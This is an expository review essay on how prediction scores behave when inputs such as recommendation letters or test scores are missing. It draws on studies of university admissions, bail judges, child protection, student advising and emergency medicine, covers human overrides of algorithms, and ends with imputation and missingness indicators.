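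A school that ranks everyone by grade average and fills its places from the top has an instability and a variability of 1, because a strong newcomer always displaces the same person, the last one admitted. If the school fills half its places by English results and half by mathematics results, its instability is still 1 but its variability is 2, because a newcomer who is good at English and a newcomer who is good at mathematics displace different people.

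Rules that try to build a balanced group can be more unstable. Dong and colleagues describe a music department that wants equal numbers of violinists and cellists. It has run out of cellists, so it fills its remaining places with bassists. If one more cellist applies, the department admits that cellist and a violinist it would have rejected, and two bassists lose their places. The instability is at least 3 because the result changes for the violinist and both bassists.

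Most models score each applicant separately and predict admission if the score is above a fixed threshold. Dong and colleagues prove that such a model can exactly reproduce an admissions rule only if the rule's instability is 0, which is impossible for a school that always fills a limited number of places. A model that ranks applicants by score and selects the top of the list can do better, but it can exactly reproduce only rules based on a single ranking.

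They then tested how much this matters, using data on 199 high school programmes in New York City. The programmes' admission rules are public, so the researchers could simulate which students each one would admit from any set of applicants. They trained models on the results for one year's applicants and gradually replaced those applicants with the next year's. They kept the rules and the share admitted the same and gave the models the inputs that the rules used, which removed most other reasons why admissions are hard to predict.

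Accuracy fell as the applicants changed, and it fell more for rules with higher instability or variability. It fell even for students who had been in the training data, because their results changed when their competitors did. Accuracy barely fell for programmes that used one ranking, and it held roughly steady for invented rules with no limit on places. The simulations show that competition alone can make a model less accurate, but they can't show how large the effect is at a college that reads essays and has no written rule.

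Changing competition can't explain the spread of scores that Lee and colleagues found, because they trained and tested their model on applicants from the same cycle. It would matter when the university used the model the following year. Suppose a college has 1,000 places and 10,000 applicants, so that its scores average 10%. If 12,500 similar people apply the next year, the same model will predict 1,250 admissions for 1,000 places, and the average score will be too high by a quarter. The scores may still put applicants in about the right order, so a limit on places reduces their accuracy as probabilities more than their usefulness for sorting applications, unless the college also wants a particular mix of people.

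Whether this uncertainty is epistemic depends on the date. After the January deadline, the college has every application and could count the cellists, so the number of cellists is a missing input. In October, when a student is deciding whether to apply, many of the competing applications don't exist yet, so no one can count the cellists.

### A past decision is not merit

Even a perfect model of admission decisions would predict only what the college's readers tended to do. If those readers undervalued some applicants, the model would give similar applicants low scores.

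Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, show how easily this happens. They took 1,112 applications to a public policy master's programme, where officers rate each applicant from 4 to 20, and altered the ratings to favour men by varying amounts. They then trained models on the altered ratings. The inputs included numerical summaries of the résumés, essays, letters and transcripts, but not gender. As the advantage given to men grew, the share of women among the applicants with the highest predictions fell. It fell to almost zero with the largest advantage, which raised men's ratings and lowered women's by 2.5 points on average. The models could favour men without being given applicants' gender because the text revealed it almost perfectly.

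Besides making scores less certain, missing inputs can shift a whole group's scores up or down, creating a bias that the original decisions did not have. When Isley and colleagues trained a model on the real ratings, it gave the male version of an application 0.67 points less on average than an otherwise similar female version. A model with a broader set of inputs, including better information about past academic performance, showed virtually no difference. The text summaries had probably lost some relevant facts that are related to gender, so the first model used gender as a substitute.

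### The same applications with and without letters

Berkeley first asked undergraduate applicants for letters of recommendation in a pilot during the 2016–17 cycle. Supporters hoped the letters would identify students who had overcome disadvantages, while opponents feared that students from poorly funded schools would get weaker letters. The university invited about 30% of Californian applicants to send letters, mainly those it expected to be borderline. About 19,300 sent them, and the second of the two official readers saw the letters.

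As Rothstein describes, the university then selected about 10,000 of these applications at random. After the university had made its decisions, a third reader rated each application without the letters. The third readers came from the same group as the second readers and worked under similar conditions. Readers with letters rated 19% of applicants "Yes" and 37% "No", while readers without letters rated 13% "Yes" and 42% "No".

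The two readers gave 59% of applicants the same rating. The reader with letters gave a higher rating to 26% and a lower one to 15%. Rothstein warns against attributing these differences for individual students to the letters, because two readers also differ in what they value, and standards may have shifted between the rounds.

A rough comparison supports the warning. Two readers without letters agreed on 65% of applications, about 22 percentage points more than expected by chance. A reader with letters and a reader without them agreed on 59%, about 21 points more than chance. If letters usually decided the rating, the second pair should have agreed much less. The comparison isn't exact, because the first readers were generally less experienced than the others, but most of the disagreement seems to have come from the readers rather than the letters.

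Rothstein also tried to measure which features of a letter made a difference. He counted words about subjects such as academic work, sport and family, and recorded each letter's length and tone. He then trained a model to use these features to predict whether the reader who saw the letters would give the higher rating. Longer letters and letters about academic strength tended to help. A letter one standard deviation stronger than average raised the chance of a higher rating by 5.7 percentage points.

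Students with letters one standard deviation stronger were also 7 percentage points more likely to be admitted. Most of that difference arose because strong applicants tend to get strong letters. When Rothstein compared students with similar grades, test results, backgrounds and ratings from readers who hadn't seen the letters, the difference shrank to about 1.4 points and was only marginally significant. In a regression that also controlled for membership of an underrepresented group, adding letter strength raised the explained share of the variance in admissions from 25.4% to 25.5%.

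That gain is very small, but it reflects only what word counts can capture. A reader may notice that a teacher has avoided calling a student honest, which a list of common words would not show.

### What the average effect of letters leaves out

Ben-Michael, Feller and Rothstein (2020), in *Varying impacts of letters of recommendation on college admissions*, used the same pilot to estimate how sending letters affected admission itself. They examined 40,541 Californian applicants to two of Berkeley's colleges, of whom 11,143 sent letters. Among the applicants who sent no letters, they gave more weight to those who resembled the senders, so that the two groups matched on grades, test results, school, family background and the first reader's rating.

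Letters raised the admission rate by about 5 percentage points on average. They made very little difference to applicants whose predicted chance of admission was below 5%, and more to those closer to admission. A hidden difference between the groups could have distorted the result, but Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate that such a difference would have to predict admission about as well as all their quantitative measures combined to change the conclusions qualitatively.

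The average effect of sending letters doesn't measure how much information they contain. Suppose every applicant in a group has a 20% chance of admission without letters. If any letter raises that to 25%, the effect is 5 points, but reading the letters doesn't help distinguish one applicant from another. If half the letters raise the chance to 40% and the other half lower it to zero, the average effect is zero, yet the letters account for a quarter of the variance in outcomes. The 5-point estimate therefore can't show how much uncertainty a model has when it lacks letters.

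The follow-up tested prediction more directly, using an index built from the previous year's decisions with only grades, test results and facts about the student and school. The index's AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen admitted applicant higher than a randomly chosen rejected one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Among applicants who sent no letters, the AUC was 0.92, even though the index ignored their essays. However, about 45% of all applicants had a predicted chance of admission below 5%, and it's relatively easy to rank them below the rest. The index was less accurate for stronger applicants, whose admission rates it underestimated.

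In the published version, Ben-Michael, Feller and Rothstein (2023) conclude that asking more applicants for letters would not meaningfully change the composition of the admitted class. Berkeley had to answer this question about composition, but a class can keep the same composition while many of its members change.

Letters may also matter less than usual at Berkeley. Its readers spend only a few minutes on each application, and the university combines their ratings mechanically. One memorable letter could have more influence at a small college where a committee discusses each applicant.

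### Adding the text to a model

A more direct test is to give the documents to the model. Lee, Thymes and colleagues (2023) did this in *Augmenting Holistic Review in University Admission using Natural Language Processing*, using 14,915 applications to a selective American university from the 2022–23 cycle. They trained models with and without the personal essay, two shorter writing supplements and teachers' letters. To turn the text into inputs, they weighted each word by how often it appeared in a document and how rare it was elsewhere, and sorted the content of each type of document into 20 topics.

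| Text given to the model | AUC with gender and race | AUC without gender and race |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.884 | 0.809 |
| Personal essay | 0.887 | 0.804 |
| Writing supplements | 0.887 | 0.829 |
| Teachers' letters | 0.884 | 0.796 |
| All of these | 0.892 | 0.821 |

When the model had gender and race, adding all the text raised the AUC by only 0.008, which was not statistically significant, and adding letters alone made no difference. Among the highest-scoring tenth of applicants, the share the university had admitted rose from 29.1% to 29.4%. Removing gender and race reduced the AUC far more than any text raised it. The writing supplements then made up some of the loss, perhaps because one of their prompts invited applicants to discuss their identity.

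Lee, Thymes and colleagues suggest that the essays and letters may contain little that grades, activities and honours don't already convey. They also say their simple methods are bound to miss nuances a human reader would notice. Both explanations could be true. The test set had about 3,000 applicants, of whom the university probably admitted about 200, so the study could also have missed a modest improvement from adding the essays and letters. The lower AUC for letters in the model without gender and race may come from learning error caused by the many extra inputs.

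Newer language models can summarise a document more as a reader would. Gaebler and colleagues used them to extract 396 measures from the transcripts, letters, résumés and essays of 13,092 applicants to a public policy master's programme. One measure was how strongly a recommender endorsed the applicant's quantitative skills. The researchers mainly wanted to predict first-semester grades in economics and statistics. Adding the measures raised the R² from 18% to 24% when the model had no results from the GRE, a standardised test for graduate applicants. When the model had GRE results, the R² was about 35% with or without the measures.

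The value of a missing document therefore depends on what other information the model has. The figures are for all four kinds of document together, and transcripts may account for much of the gain because the outcome being predicted was grades.

When Gaebler and colleagues instead predicted the programme's admission decisions from the full range of measures and the applicants' demographic characteristics, the AUC was 0.89. Other researchers got similar results at other institutions with less information. AUCs from different sets of applicants aren't strictly comparable, and the extraction may still have lost something important. But if admission were hard to predict mainly because letters and essays are missing, one would expect a model with their contents to have an AUC closer to 1.

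### Essays written by AI

Most of this evidence comes from essays written before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, or within about a year of it. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026), a second paper on the same master's programme, examines how essays have changed since. The researchers ran a commercial AI detector on the essays of 7,462 applicants from 2020 to 2025, and it flagged almost none from before ChatGPT. In the 2025 cycle, 56% of applicants submitted at least one essay that was probably written mostly by AI, which the programme forbids. The share was 69% among international applicants and 39% among Americans.

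The essays improved sharply, especially those by international applicants. Their grammar, style and clarity improved more than their substance. A well-written essay is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be that the applicant writes well. A model trained on essays from 2019 might have learned to reward clean grammar, and today it would partly reward chatbot use.

Applicants who submitted AI-written essays were still less likely to get in. After adjusting for hundreds of other facts about each applicant, the study estimates that each such essay lowered the chance of admission by 1.5 percentage points, or about 3.5 points for the typical applicant who used AI. When it also adjusts for essay quality, it estimates a drop of 2.6 points per essay. These estimates cover the 2023 and 2024 cycles, and unmeasured differences between applicants could explain part of them.

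The programme did not screen essays for AI, so any penalty had to come from individual readers' suspicions. In an experiment, five admissions officers judged whether essays were AI-written, with an AUC of 0.70 when compared with the detector. They also gave lower ratings to essays they suspected, even after the researchers controlled for quality and for whether AI had actually written them. An applicant's result may now depend partly on whether the reader is suspicious, which would make the decision more random.

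The study did not test whether essays have become worse at predicting admission or success in the programme. Parents and teachers have always helped with essays, and an essay can still report an experience that appears nowhere else in the file, even if the applicant had help writing it. But a college can't assume that the essays missing from its model contain the same information as they did in 2019. It should test them on recent applications before spending money on adding them.

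### Using the score to order the reading

The evidence supports using a score like Lee and colleagues' to decide which applications to read first and how to divide the work among readers. The model found more of the eventual admits than the test-based method did, and sorting doesn't require the score to be exactly right for any one applicant. Within the same year, the university could also use each pool's average score to estimate how many applicants it would admit from that pool. Lee and colleagues suggest that it could set a goal of doubling the admission rate in the lower pools, to encourage staff to look for good applicants who don't fit the usual pattern.

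The score doesn't justify rejecting anyone without reading the file. In the test data, 25 of the 309 admitted applicants were outside the model's top pool, and 14 of those were in its bottom pool. The test data were a fifth of all applications, so in a full year the university would lose about 125 of the people it now admits if it read only the top pool, and about 70 if it rejected only the bottom pool unread. Lee and colleagues contrast their proposal with an earlier system at the University of Texas at Austin, which was meant to save time by giving people fewer graduate applications to read.

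The score also isn't enough to choose between two applicants. Lee and colleagues point out that a student in the highest of their ten pools isn't necessarily stronger than one in the pool below. The first may resemble past admits more closely in the data available to the model, while the second has better letters.

Applicants should be equally cautious about treating such a score as their personal chance of admission. New York City gives students a rough estimate of their chances at each high school programme by applying the programmes' published rules to simulated sets of applicants. But this method can't be used for a college that reads essays and balances its class, because the college has no such rules to apply.

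Even the order in which staff read applications may affect their decisions. The university's staff started with the top pool and went through the applications repeatedly until they had filled the year's target. When they reached an applicant whom the model had ranked low, fewer places might have been left, or they might already have expected a weak file. Lee and colleagues could not measure any such effect with past data, and they call for a randomised trial.

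## Do people who see the missing information correct the score?

People who see facts that a model lacks often use them, but they don't always make better decisions. Studies of child protection and student advising suggest that people can make useful corrections. In a study of bail judges, however, nine in ten did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. In a college admissions experiment, officers' decisions hardly depended on which of two scores they saw, but the experiment could not show whether the officers were correcting the scores or ignoring them.

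### Two scores for the same applicant

Applicants with high scores also tend to have stronger files, so comparing them with low-scoring applicants can't show how much the score influences an admissions officer. A researcher would have to vary the score at random, but it would be unfair to give some applicants a score known to be worse. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) solved this problem by using predictive multiplicity, which means that equally accurate models can give the same applicant different scores, so neither model's scores are known to be worse.

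They ran their experiment at a selective American university during the 2022 regular admissions cycle, with 19,545 applications. They built two models with the same inputs and method, both much like the 2023 admissions model. They trained one on the 2020–21 applications and the other on those plus the previous year's. On early applicants from the new cycle, the models' AUCs were 0.81 and 0.82. Each model then scored every regular applicant from 1 to 10, and a random draw decided which of the two scores appeared beside the application. Officers didn't know which model had produced the score. They could use it to decide where to focus, but the university had no rule for accepting or rejecting anyone based on it.

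The models gave different scores to 73.2% of applicants, or 14,305 people. For these applicants the two scores were about two points apart on average. The researchers wanted to estimate

E[*Y*(*H*) − *Y*(*L*)],

where *Y*(*H*) is an applicant's result if officers see the higher score and *Y*(*L*) is the result if they see the lower one. Nobody can observe both results for one person. But because chance decided who was shown the higher score, the difference in admission rates between the two groups estimates the average effect.

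Showing the higher score raised the admission rate by 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.1 points, so the true effect could be zero or large enough to matter. The university admitted about 4.2% of these applicants, so an effect of 1.1 points would be roughly a quarter of the admission rate. At that size, about 75 more of the applicants whose lower score was shown would have been admitted if the higher one had been shown instead.

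The effect did not grow steadily with the gap between the scores. When the scores were three points apart, the university admitted about 4.0% of applicants shown the higher score and 1.6% of those shown the lower. When they were five points apart, it admitted 1 of 230 applicants shown the higher score and 11 of 232 shown the lower. (The paper's table gives some of these differences the opposite sign, but these figures follow from the admission rates it lists.) Either difference alone would rarely arise by chance, but it is hard to think why officers would behave in both ways. Lee, Alvero and colleagues conclude that there is no consistent pattern, which seems fair.

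Lee, Alvero and colleagues acknowledge that this null result has at least two explanations. Officers may have paid little attention to the score, or they may have given it real weight but treated a difference of a point or two as unimportant. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. It also can't show whether the decisions were right, or whether having a score at all changed them, because every applicant had one.

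The experiment also doesn't directly test whether officers correct for missing information. Both models lacked recommendation letters and counsellors' reports, and their scores differed because they had learned from different past applicants. The experiment therefore shows that differences in training data had little effect on admissions, at least on average. To find out whether people use what they see in a letter, researchers need to compare their judgements with outcomes.

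### Testing for information the model lacks

A person can be less accurate than a model and still have useful information that the model lacks. In the group of applicants with a score of 0.30, the admission rate is 0.60 for those with a strong letter and 0.10 for those with a weak one. Suppose a scholarship officer reads the letters but judges them badly, predicting admission for 80% of applicants with strong letters and 40% of those with weak ones. These predictions are wrong 43% of the time, while always predicting refusal, without seeing the letters, would be wrong only 30% of the time. Yet the college admits 39% of the applicants the officer favours and 19% of the others. Adding the officer's opinion to the model as an input would therefore improve its score, although replacing the score with that opinion would make the predictions worse.

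Emergency physicians in the study of stomach and gut bleeding were in a similar position. Alur and colleagues compared the physicians' admission decisions with simple rules for admitting every patient whose Glasgow-Blatchford score was above some value.

| Who gets admitted | Share of patients admitted | Correct decisions | Patients needing hospital care who were admitted | Other patients sent home |
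|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians' choice | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The physicians made more unnecessary admissions than any of these three rules, but they missed almost no one who needed care. The rule with the most correct decisions would send home 27% of the patients who needed care, which few hospitals would accept. But the rule that admits patients with a score above 2 caught nearly as many patients who needed care as the physicians did, and admitted far fewer people overall. Only the comparison of matched pairs showed the physicians' extra knowledge.

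Comparing patients with identical score inputs can show that physicians know something extra on average, but it seldom shows which patients would benefit from their opinion. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) sorted 2,893 of the patients by the score's nine inputs and got 669 groups, most with only a handful of people. When they grouped patients by the score itself, the physicians' decisions were still related to outcomes at most scores, including those just above and below the recommended cut-off for admission.

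Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, develop a method between these two extremes. They call a group of cases *S* indistinguishable to a set of models if no model *f* in the set can predict much about the outcome within the group:

|Cov(*f*(*X*), *Y* | *X* ∈ *S*)| ≤ α,

where α is a small number. The analyst then checks whether a person's prediction *Ŷ* is related to the outcome in that group. If it is, a regression of the outcome on the person's prediction lowers the average squared error by

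Cov(*Y*, *Ŷ*)² / Var(*Ŷ*).

The variance of a prediction between 0 and 1 is at most 1/4, so the improvement is at least 4 Cov(*Y*, *Ŷ*)². Alur, Raghavan and Shah prove that the combined prediction improves on every model in the set by at least this amount minus 2α.

For the careless scholarship officer, the covariance is 0.048 and the improvement is about 0.009. An officer who reported exactly which letters were strong would have a covariance of 0.12 and an improvement of 0.06, which is the letter's whole contribution to the variance. The careless officer has access to the same letters but achieves less than a sixth of that improvement.

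Alur, Raghavan and Shah applied the method to 500 chest X-rays that might show a collapsed lung. Overall, three radiologists did about as well as eight leading algorithms. But for 148 of the X-rays (29.6%), all eight algorithms predicted a collapsed lung. In that group, the radiologists correctly cleared between 19% and 48% of the patients without the condition, but missed between 7% and 27% of those who had it.

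The radiologists saw only the X-rays, so their advantage did not come from knowing the patients' histories. A person can therefore pass this kind of test by making better use of the same inputs. The study defined the right answer as the majority vote of five other radiologists, which may also have helped the radiologists. Because the study compared yes-or-no answers, it ignored any differences in the algorithms' confidence within the group.

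In a second experiment, people looked at photographs of teams that had attempted an escape-room puzzle and guessed which had succeeded. The models did not see the photographs and received only 33 facts about each one, such as the number of people and their ages. The best model was right 72.2% of the time, and the best-performing group of people was right 67.3% of the time. Among photographs that the model scored alike, the people's guesses still helped predict which teams had succeeded.

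### Outcomes known only for the people selected

These tests depend on knowing how each case turned out, but decisions often prevent researchers from finding out. A court can observe whether a defendant misses a hearing or is arrested again only if a judge releases that defendant. A college learns the grades of the students who enrol, but not how rejected applicants would have done there. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, attributes it to judging a new system with data from the decisions it is supposed to improve.

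Missing inputs make the problem worse. Suppose 100 defendants have the same risk score, but the judge can see that 60 of them have a relative in court who is ready to take them in. The judge releases those 60, and 10% of them later miss court or are arrested. The judge jails the other 40, and 30% of them would have missed court or been arrested if released. An analyst who sees only the score and the outcomes of the released defendants would expect 10 incidents if the court released all 100, but the true number is 18. This estimate would make an algorithm that released everyone look safer than it is, because the judge chose whom to release using information that the score lacks.

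If a court assigns cases more or less at random, all judges see similar defendants, and analysts can use differences between judges to estimate what would happen if everyone were released. Suppose one judge releases 60 of every 100 defendants and has 6 incidents, and another releases 80 and has 12. A straight line through these points predicts 18 incidents if all 100 were released. Analysts have to assume that the trend continues beyond the most lenient judge, and they can't fully check this.

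Researchers also need to compare judges with an algorithm at the same release rate, because a judge who releases more people will usually have more incidents, even if that judge is excellent at recognising who is dangerous. Kleinberg and colleagues made this kind of comparison in earlier work on bail and found that an algorithm could do substantially better than a judge working alone.

In some studies, the outcome is known for nearly everyone. In the study of emergency patients, Alur and colleagues counted a return to hospital within 30 days as a sign that a patient should have been admitted, which captures many of the mistakes physicians made in sending patients home. The admissions experiment has no missing results because every applicant receives a decision, but it doesn't assess whether those decisions were good.

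### Child protection and student advising

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, social workers see a risk score when they decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Lee, Alvero and colleagues report that a 2022 study by Cheng and colleagues found that the workers' judgement reduced the gap between the investigation rates of Black and white children from 20% under the algorithm alone to 9%. The smaller gap shows that the workers changed the pattern of decisions, but not that they investigated the right families.

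Better evidence of correction comes from cases where the score was wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied workers who screened calls to a child welfare hotline. The workers were less likely to follow the tool when it displayed an incorrect estimate of risk, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. The researchers found no sign that workers followed recommendations to investigate more readily for one racial group than another.

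In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) measured what happened to children in a randomised trial of 4,681 cases in an American county. Teams of social workers could consult an algorithm for some families but not for others. The algorithm used past child welfare records to predict whether a child would enter foster care within two years, and gave a score from 1 to 20. The workers could already look up those records. They also had the caller's account of what was happening now, and could disregard the score.

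Children in the group with the algorithm had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. The hospital records covered children whether or not anyone had investigated their families, which largely avoids the selective labels problem. The number of investigations stayed about the same. Workers investigated more of the children who were later harmed and fewer of those in better health, but they did not simply investigate more of the children with high scores. Notes from their discussions suggest that the score saved them work searching through a family's past and let them concentrate on what had changed.

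This is strong evidence that the workers did better with the score than without it. It is less certain that the workers did better than the score alone would have, because Grimon and Mills could not legally or practically let the algorithm decide. They instead estimated the outcomes of rules based only on the score, and concluded that the workers who had the score probably did better. That conclusion depends on their statistical assumptions as well as on the randomised comparison.

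In a randomised trial at Georgia State University, 520 students had specially trained advisers with access to software that flagged students at academic risk. After four years, these students' grade average was 0.16 points higher than the control group's. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) examined the advisers' records of 5,269 meetings to see whether the advisers had used facts that no algorithm had. One student had a medical condition that made it hard to walk far. The adviser worked out a timetable with classrooms close together, and the student earned high grades that semester.

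Schechtman and colleagues tested whether the advisers' actions were related to students' later grades or continued enrolment after accounting for the recorded data. They found a relationship for five kinds of action. From this they estimate that advisers plausibly used information outside those data to target about two in three of their actions.

"Plausibly" matters because an adviser's action can change the outcome, whereas a prediction usually doesn't. If advisers gave useful advice to randomly chosen students, those students would still tend to get better grades, even though the advisers had used no special knowledge. The opposite error is also possible. If advisers concentrate on students with a family emergency, helpful advice may be associated with poor grades.

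Schechtman and colleagues therefore call an action expertly targeted if it helps the student, the adviser chose it because of information the algorithm lacked, and it helps more because of that information. They prove that recorded features, actions and outcomes alone can't establish all three conditions. The advisers' written comments provide some support for expert targeting, since they often mention money problems, personal circumstances and career plans. But the researchers did not have the risk predictions the advisers saw at the time, so they could not check directly when advisers had departed from them. Georgia State was the only one of eleven institutions in the wider trial with significant positive effects, so advisers elsewhere may not do as well.

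### Judges who override an algorithm

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) compared bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city with the algorithm that advised them. They used differences between judges to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, and compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate.

The judges' overrides added an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, to the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again. Only 10% of the judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. Nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random choices.

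The law in that city allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, which makes it less likely that they had other aims, such as sparing a defendant from losing a job. The results were also similar when Angelova and colleagues used other definitions of misconduct or analyzed groups separately by race, age and type of charge.

The more accurate judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the less accurate ones, and for defendants with similar records. The difference in accuracy seems to come from how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the more accurate judges gave more importance to mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the less accurate judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also overreacted to recent events. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent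 crime, they jailed more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases, with no detectable improvement in misconduct rates.

Poor decisions do not seem to be confined to one city. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions?* reports that the economist Ashesh Rambachan analysed 758,027 pretrial decisions in New York City and found that at least 32% of judges made decisions inconsistent with maximising expected utility, meaning that they could not have been choosing the best expected result by a consistent standard.

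Kentucky judges had long received risk assessments, and in 2011 the state began recommending that they not require money bail for defendants rated low or moderate risk. The release rate for these defendants rose by only 4 percentage points, from 63% to 67%. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendation, according to the American Constitution Society (2018). According to Lee, Alvero and colleagues, Albright (2019) found that judges overrode the recommendation in favour of harsher terms more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones, which widened racial disparities in detention.

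*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025), a later study of the same policy, separates the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the prediction behind it. For cases near the cut-off between moderate and high risk, recommending leniency increased decisions not to require money bail by 30–40%. This can be consistent with the small rise in releases, because some defendants would have paid bail and gone home anyway.

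The recommendation affected judges' decisions even when the score could give them almost no new information. For people charged with minor offences who had no recorded risk factors, lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points. Albright suggests that judges felt safer being lenient because they could put some of the blame on the recommendation if something went wrong. So people may follow or override advice for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. This may help explain the different result in admissions, where the university presented the score as a rough guide and recommended no decision.

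### When access to the missing input helps

Extra facts are most likely to help a reviewer when they predict the outcome and the reviewer gives them about the right weight. Knowing what information the score already uses also helps. An officer who sees excellent grades and a high score may count both in an applicant's favour, although the score is high partly because of the grades. A letter that the model never received is a better reason to depart from the score. The social workers in the randomised trial knew that the algorithm summarised past records, so they could look for what it left out.

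According to Angelova and colleagues, Agarwal and colleagues found in 2023 that showing radiologists an algorithm's predictions made them more likely, on average, to reach the right decision only when they also had contextual information.

Extra facts are more likely to add noise when a reviewer gives weight to striking details that predict little, and more likely to add bias when those details are related to race or class. Reviewers who see the same information can differ greatly in accuracy, so letting all of them override a score may be worse than letting none of them do so. Angelova and colleagues argue that the best rule for human oversight varies by setting because it depends on how well the people involved predict.

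An institution can also ask for a person's judgement without letting it replace the score. In the emergency data, Alur, Laine and colleagues divided patients into seven groups within which simple decision trees could do little to predict how outcomes differed. A hospital could then consult physicians about patients in the groups where their judgement adds information and rely on the score for the rest. To do this, it would need past cases with both physicians' judgements and reliable outcomes, and the groups may change if the patient population changes.

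Admissions offices seldom have an outcome that would show whether an officer was right to depart from a score. They see college grades only for the students they admit, and grades are only part of what they are looking for. Readers in the Berkeley letters pilot also disagreed with one another, which is another reason for caution. A college could ask several officers to rate the same files with and without the letters. If the letters help officers correct the score consistently, officers who have read them should agree more closely about which applicants' scores are wrong.

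## What should be done when an input is missing?

An institution that lacks an input for someone can score the person from the remaining inputs, obtain the missing one, give no score, or draw lots among people whose scores are close. Obtaining the input is usually best if it could change the decision and costs less than a better decision is worth. If that isn't possible, a score can still be useful, but replacing the missing input with an average, as is common, can distort it. Giving no score helps only if somebody can then find out more, and a lottery makes most sense once the institution has all the information it can afford.

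### Filling in a value

The simplest form of imputation fills a blank with the average of the known values. This gives the wrong probability unless the score changes linearly with the input.

In the group of applicants whose admission rate is 0.30, the rate is 0.60 for those with strong letters and 0.10 for those with weak ones. If a strong letter is coded as 1 and a weak letter as 0, the average value is 0.4, because 40% of the group have strong letters. If the college's model is a logistic regression, it adds up the effects of the inputs on the log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The log-odds are 0.41 with a strong letter and −2.20 with a weak one. An applicant with a filled-in value of 0.4, which matches no actual letter, gets log-odds of about −1.16. This is a score of 24%, but the college admits 30% of these applicants.

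The correct calculation finds the score for each value the letter could have and then averages the scores, weighted by how likely each value is:

P(*Y* = 1 | *x*) = Σ P(*Y* = 1 | *x*, *z*) P(*z* | *x*), summed over the possible values of *z*.

In the example, the weighted average is 0.4 × 0.60 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.30. Fumanal-Idocin, Fernandez-Peralta and Andreu-Perez (2025) point out in *Model-Agnostic Dynamic Feature Selection with Uncertainty Quantification* that filling in the mean replaces the whole range of possible letters with a single one. They add that the better method, averaging over the possible values, requires a lot of data to learn how likely each value is.

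Imputation can also mislead an analyst who studies past records. If half of the values in a column are missing and the analyst fills them all with the mean, the variance of the column falls by about half. More sophisticated best guesses also reduce the variance, but by less. *Predicting missing values* (Van Buuren, 2026) shows that such guesses distort correlations, slopes and the share of variance that a model appears to explain, and that adding random noise to them removes the bias. A single noisy guess should not be used to score one applicant, because the score would be 60% or 10% by luck. Averaging the scores from many noisy guesses gives about 30% again.

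### Blanks that carry information

How to treat a missing value depends on why it is missing. Statisticians call values "missing completely at random" if the gaps have nothing to do with the people concerned, as when a machine breaks down. Values are "missing at random" if the gaps depend only on recorded facts, as when a hospital skips a test for patients under 40 and records everyone's age. They are "missing not at random" if the gaps depend on the missing values themselves, as when people with very high incomes leave the income question blank. Averaging over plausible values generally assumes one of the first two cases, because the analyst learns what is plausible from people whose values are known.

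Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima (2026), in *Prediction with Missing Data*, give an example from emergency medicine. A model predicts severe brain injury partly from whether the patient takes blood thinners, but a patient with a severe injury may be unable to say, so a missing answer is a sign of higher risk. Suppose that 5% of all patients have such an injury, but 20% of those who can't report their medication do. Without any other inputs, a model that ignores the missing answer predicts a 5% risk for a patient who can't answer, and a model that uses it predicts 20%. Catoire and colleagues treat these as correct answers to two different questions, and they recommend that analysts choose between them before building the model.

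Analysts usually make use of the fact that a value is missing by adding a missingness indicator, an extra input that equals 1 if the value is missing and 0 if it is present. They fill the blank with any constant, and the model learns from past cases what outcomes tend to accompany the indicator. A sufficiently flexible model with enough data doesn't need the indicator, because it can learn to treat the constant as a sign that the value is missing. Filling in the mean therefore does less harm when the model was trained on records filled in the same way than when it was trained on complete records. Another option is to train a separate model for each pattern of missing inputs, but 10 inputs can produce 1,024 patterns, most of which will be rare.

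Catoire and colleagues compared several methods in five simulated situations, with up to 70% of one input's values missing. Separate models and methods with indicators came very close to the best possible accuracy in all five. Imputation without indicators did so only in the two where the fact that a value was missing gave no further information about the outcome. Indicators also worked better than both simple and advanced imputation in *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025), which used hospital data to predict bloodstream infection in patients with a central line, a tube placed in a large vein.

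Indicators can become misleading when the reasons for missing values change. If the hospital started to look up prescriptions in a pharmacy database, a blank would no longer mean that the patient couldn't speak, but the old model would still treat it as a sign of injury. According to the infection study, missingness may differ between hospitals, and within one hospital over time. A model that ignores blanks is less accurate while the old pattern lasts, but safer if the pattern is likely to change.

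### Withheld test scores

A blank can be hard to interpret in test-optional admissions. Suppose half the applicants with a certain record have an SAT score of 1450 and the other half have 1300. If the testing company lost some results at random, the best guess for a blank would be the average, 1375. If everyone with 1450 sent the score and everyone with 1300 withheld it, a blank would mean 1300. Now suppose a third of the applicants with 1450 also withhold their scores because they don't realise that the scores would help. A quarter of the blanks then belong to applicants with 1450. A model with an indicator for missing scores would make the same prediction for all the applicants with blanks, which would be too low for that quarter and slightly too high for the rest.

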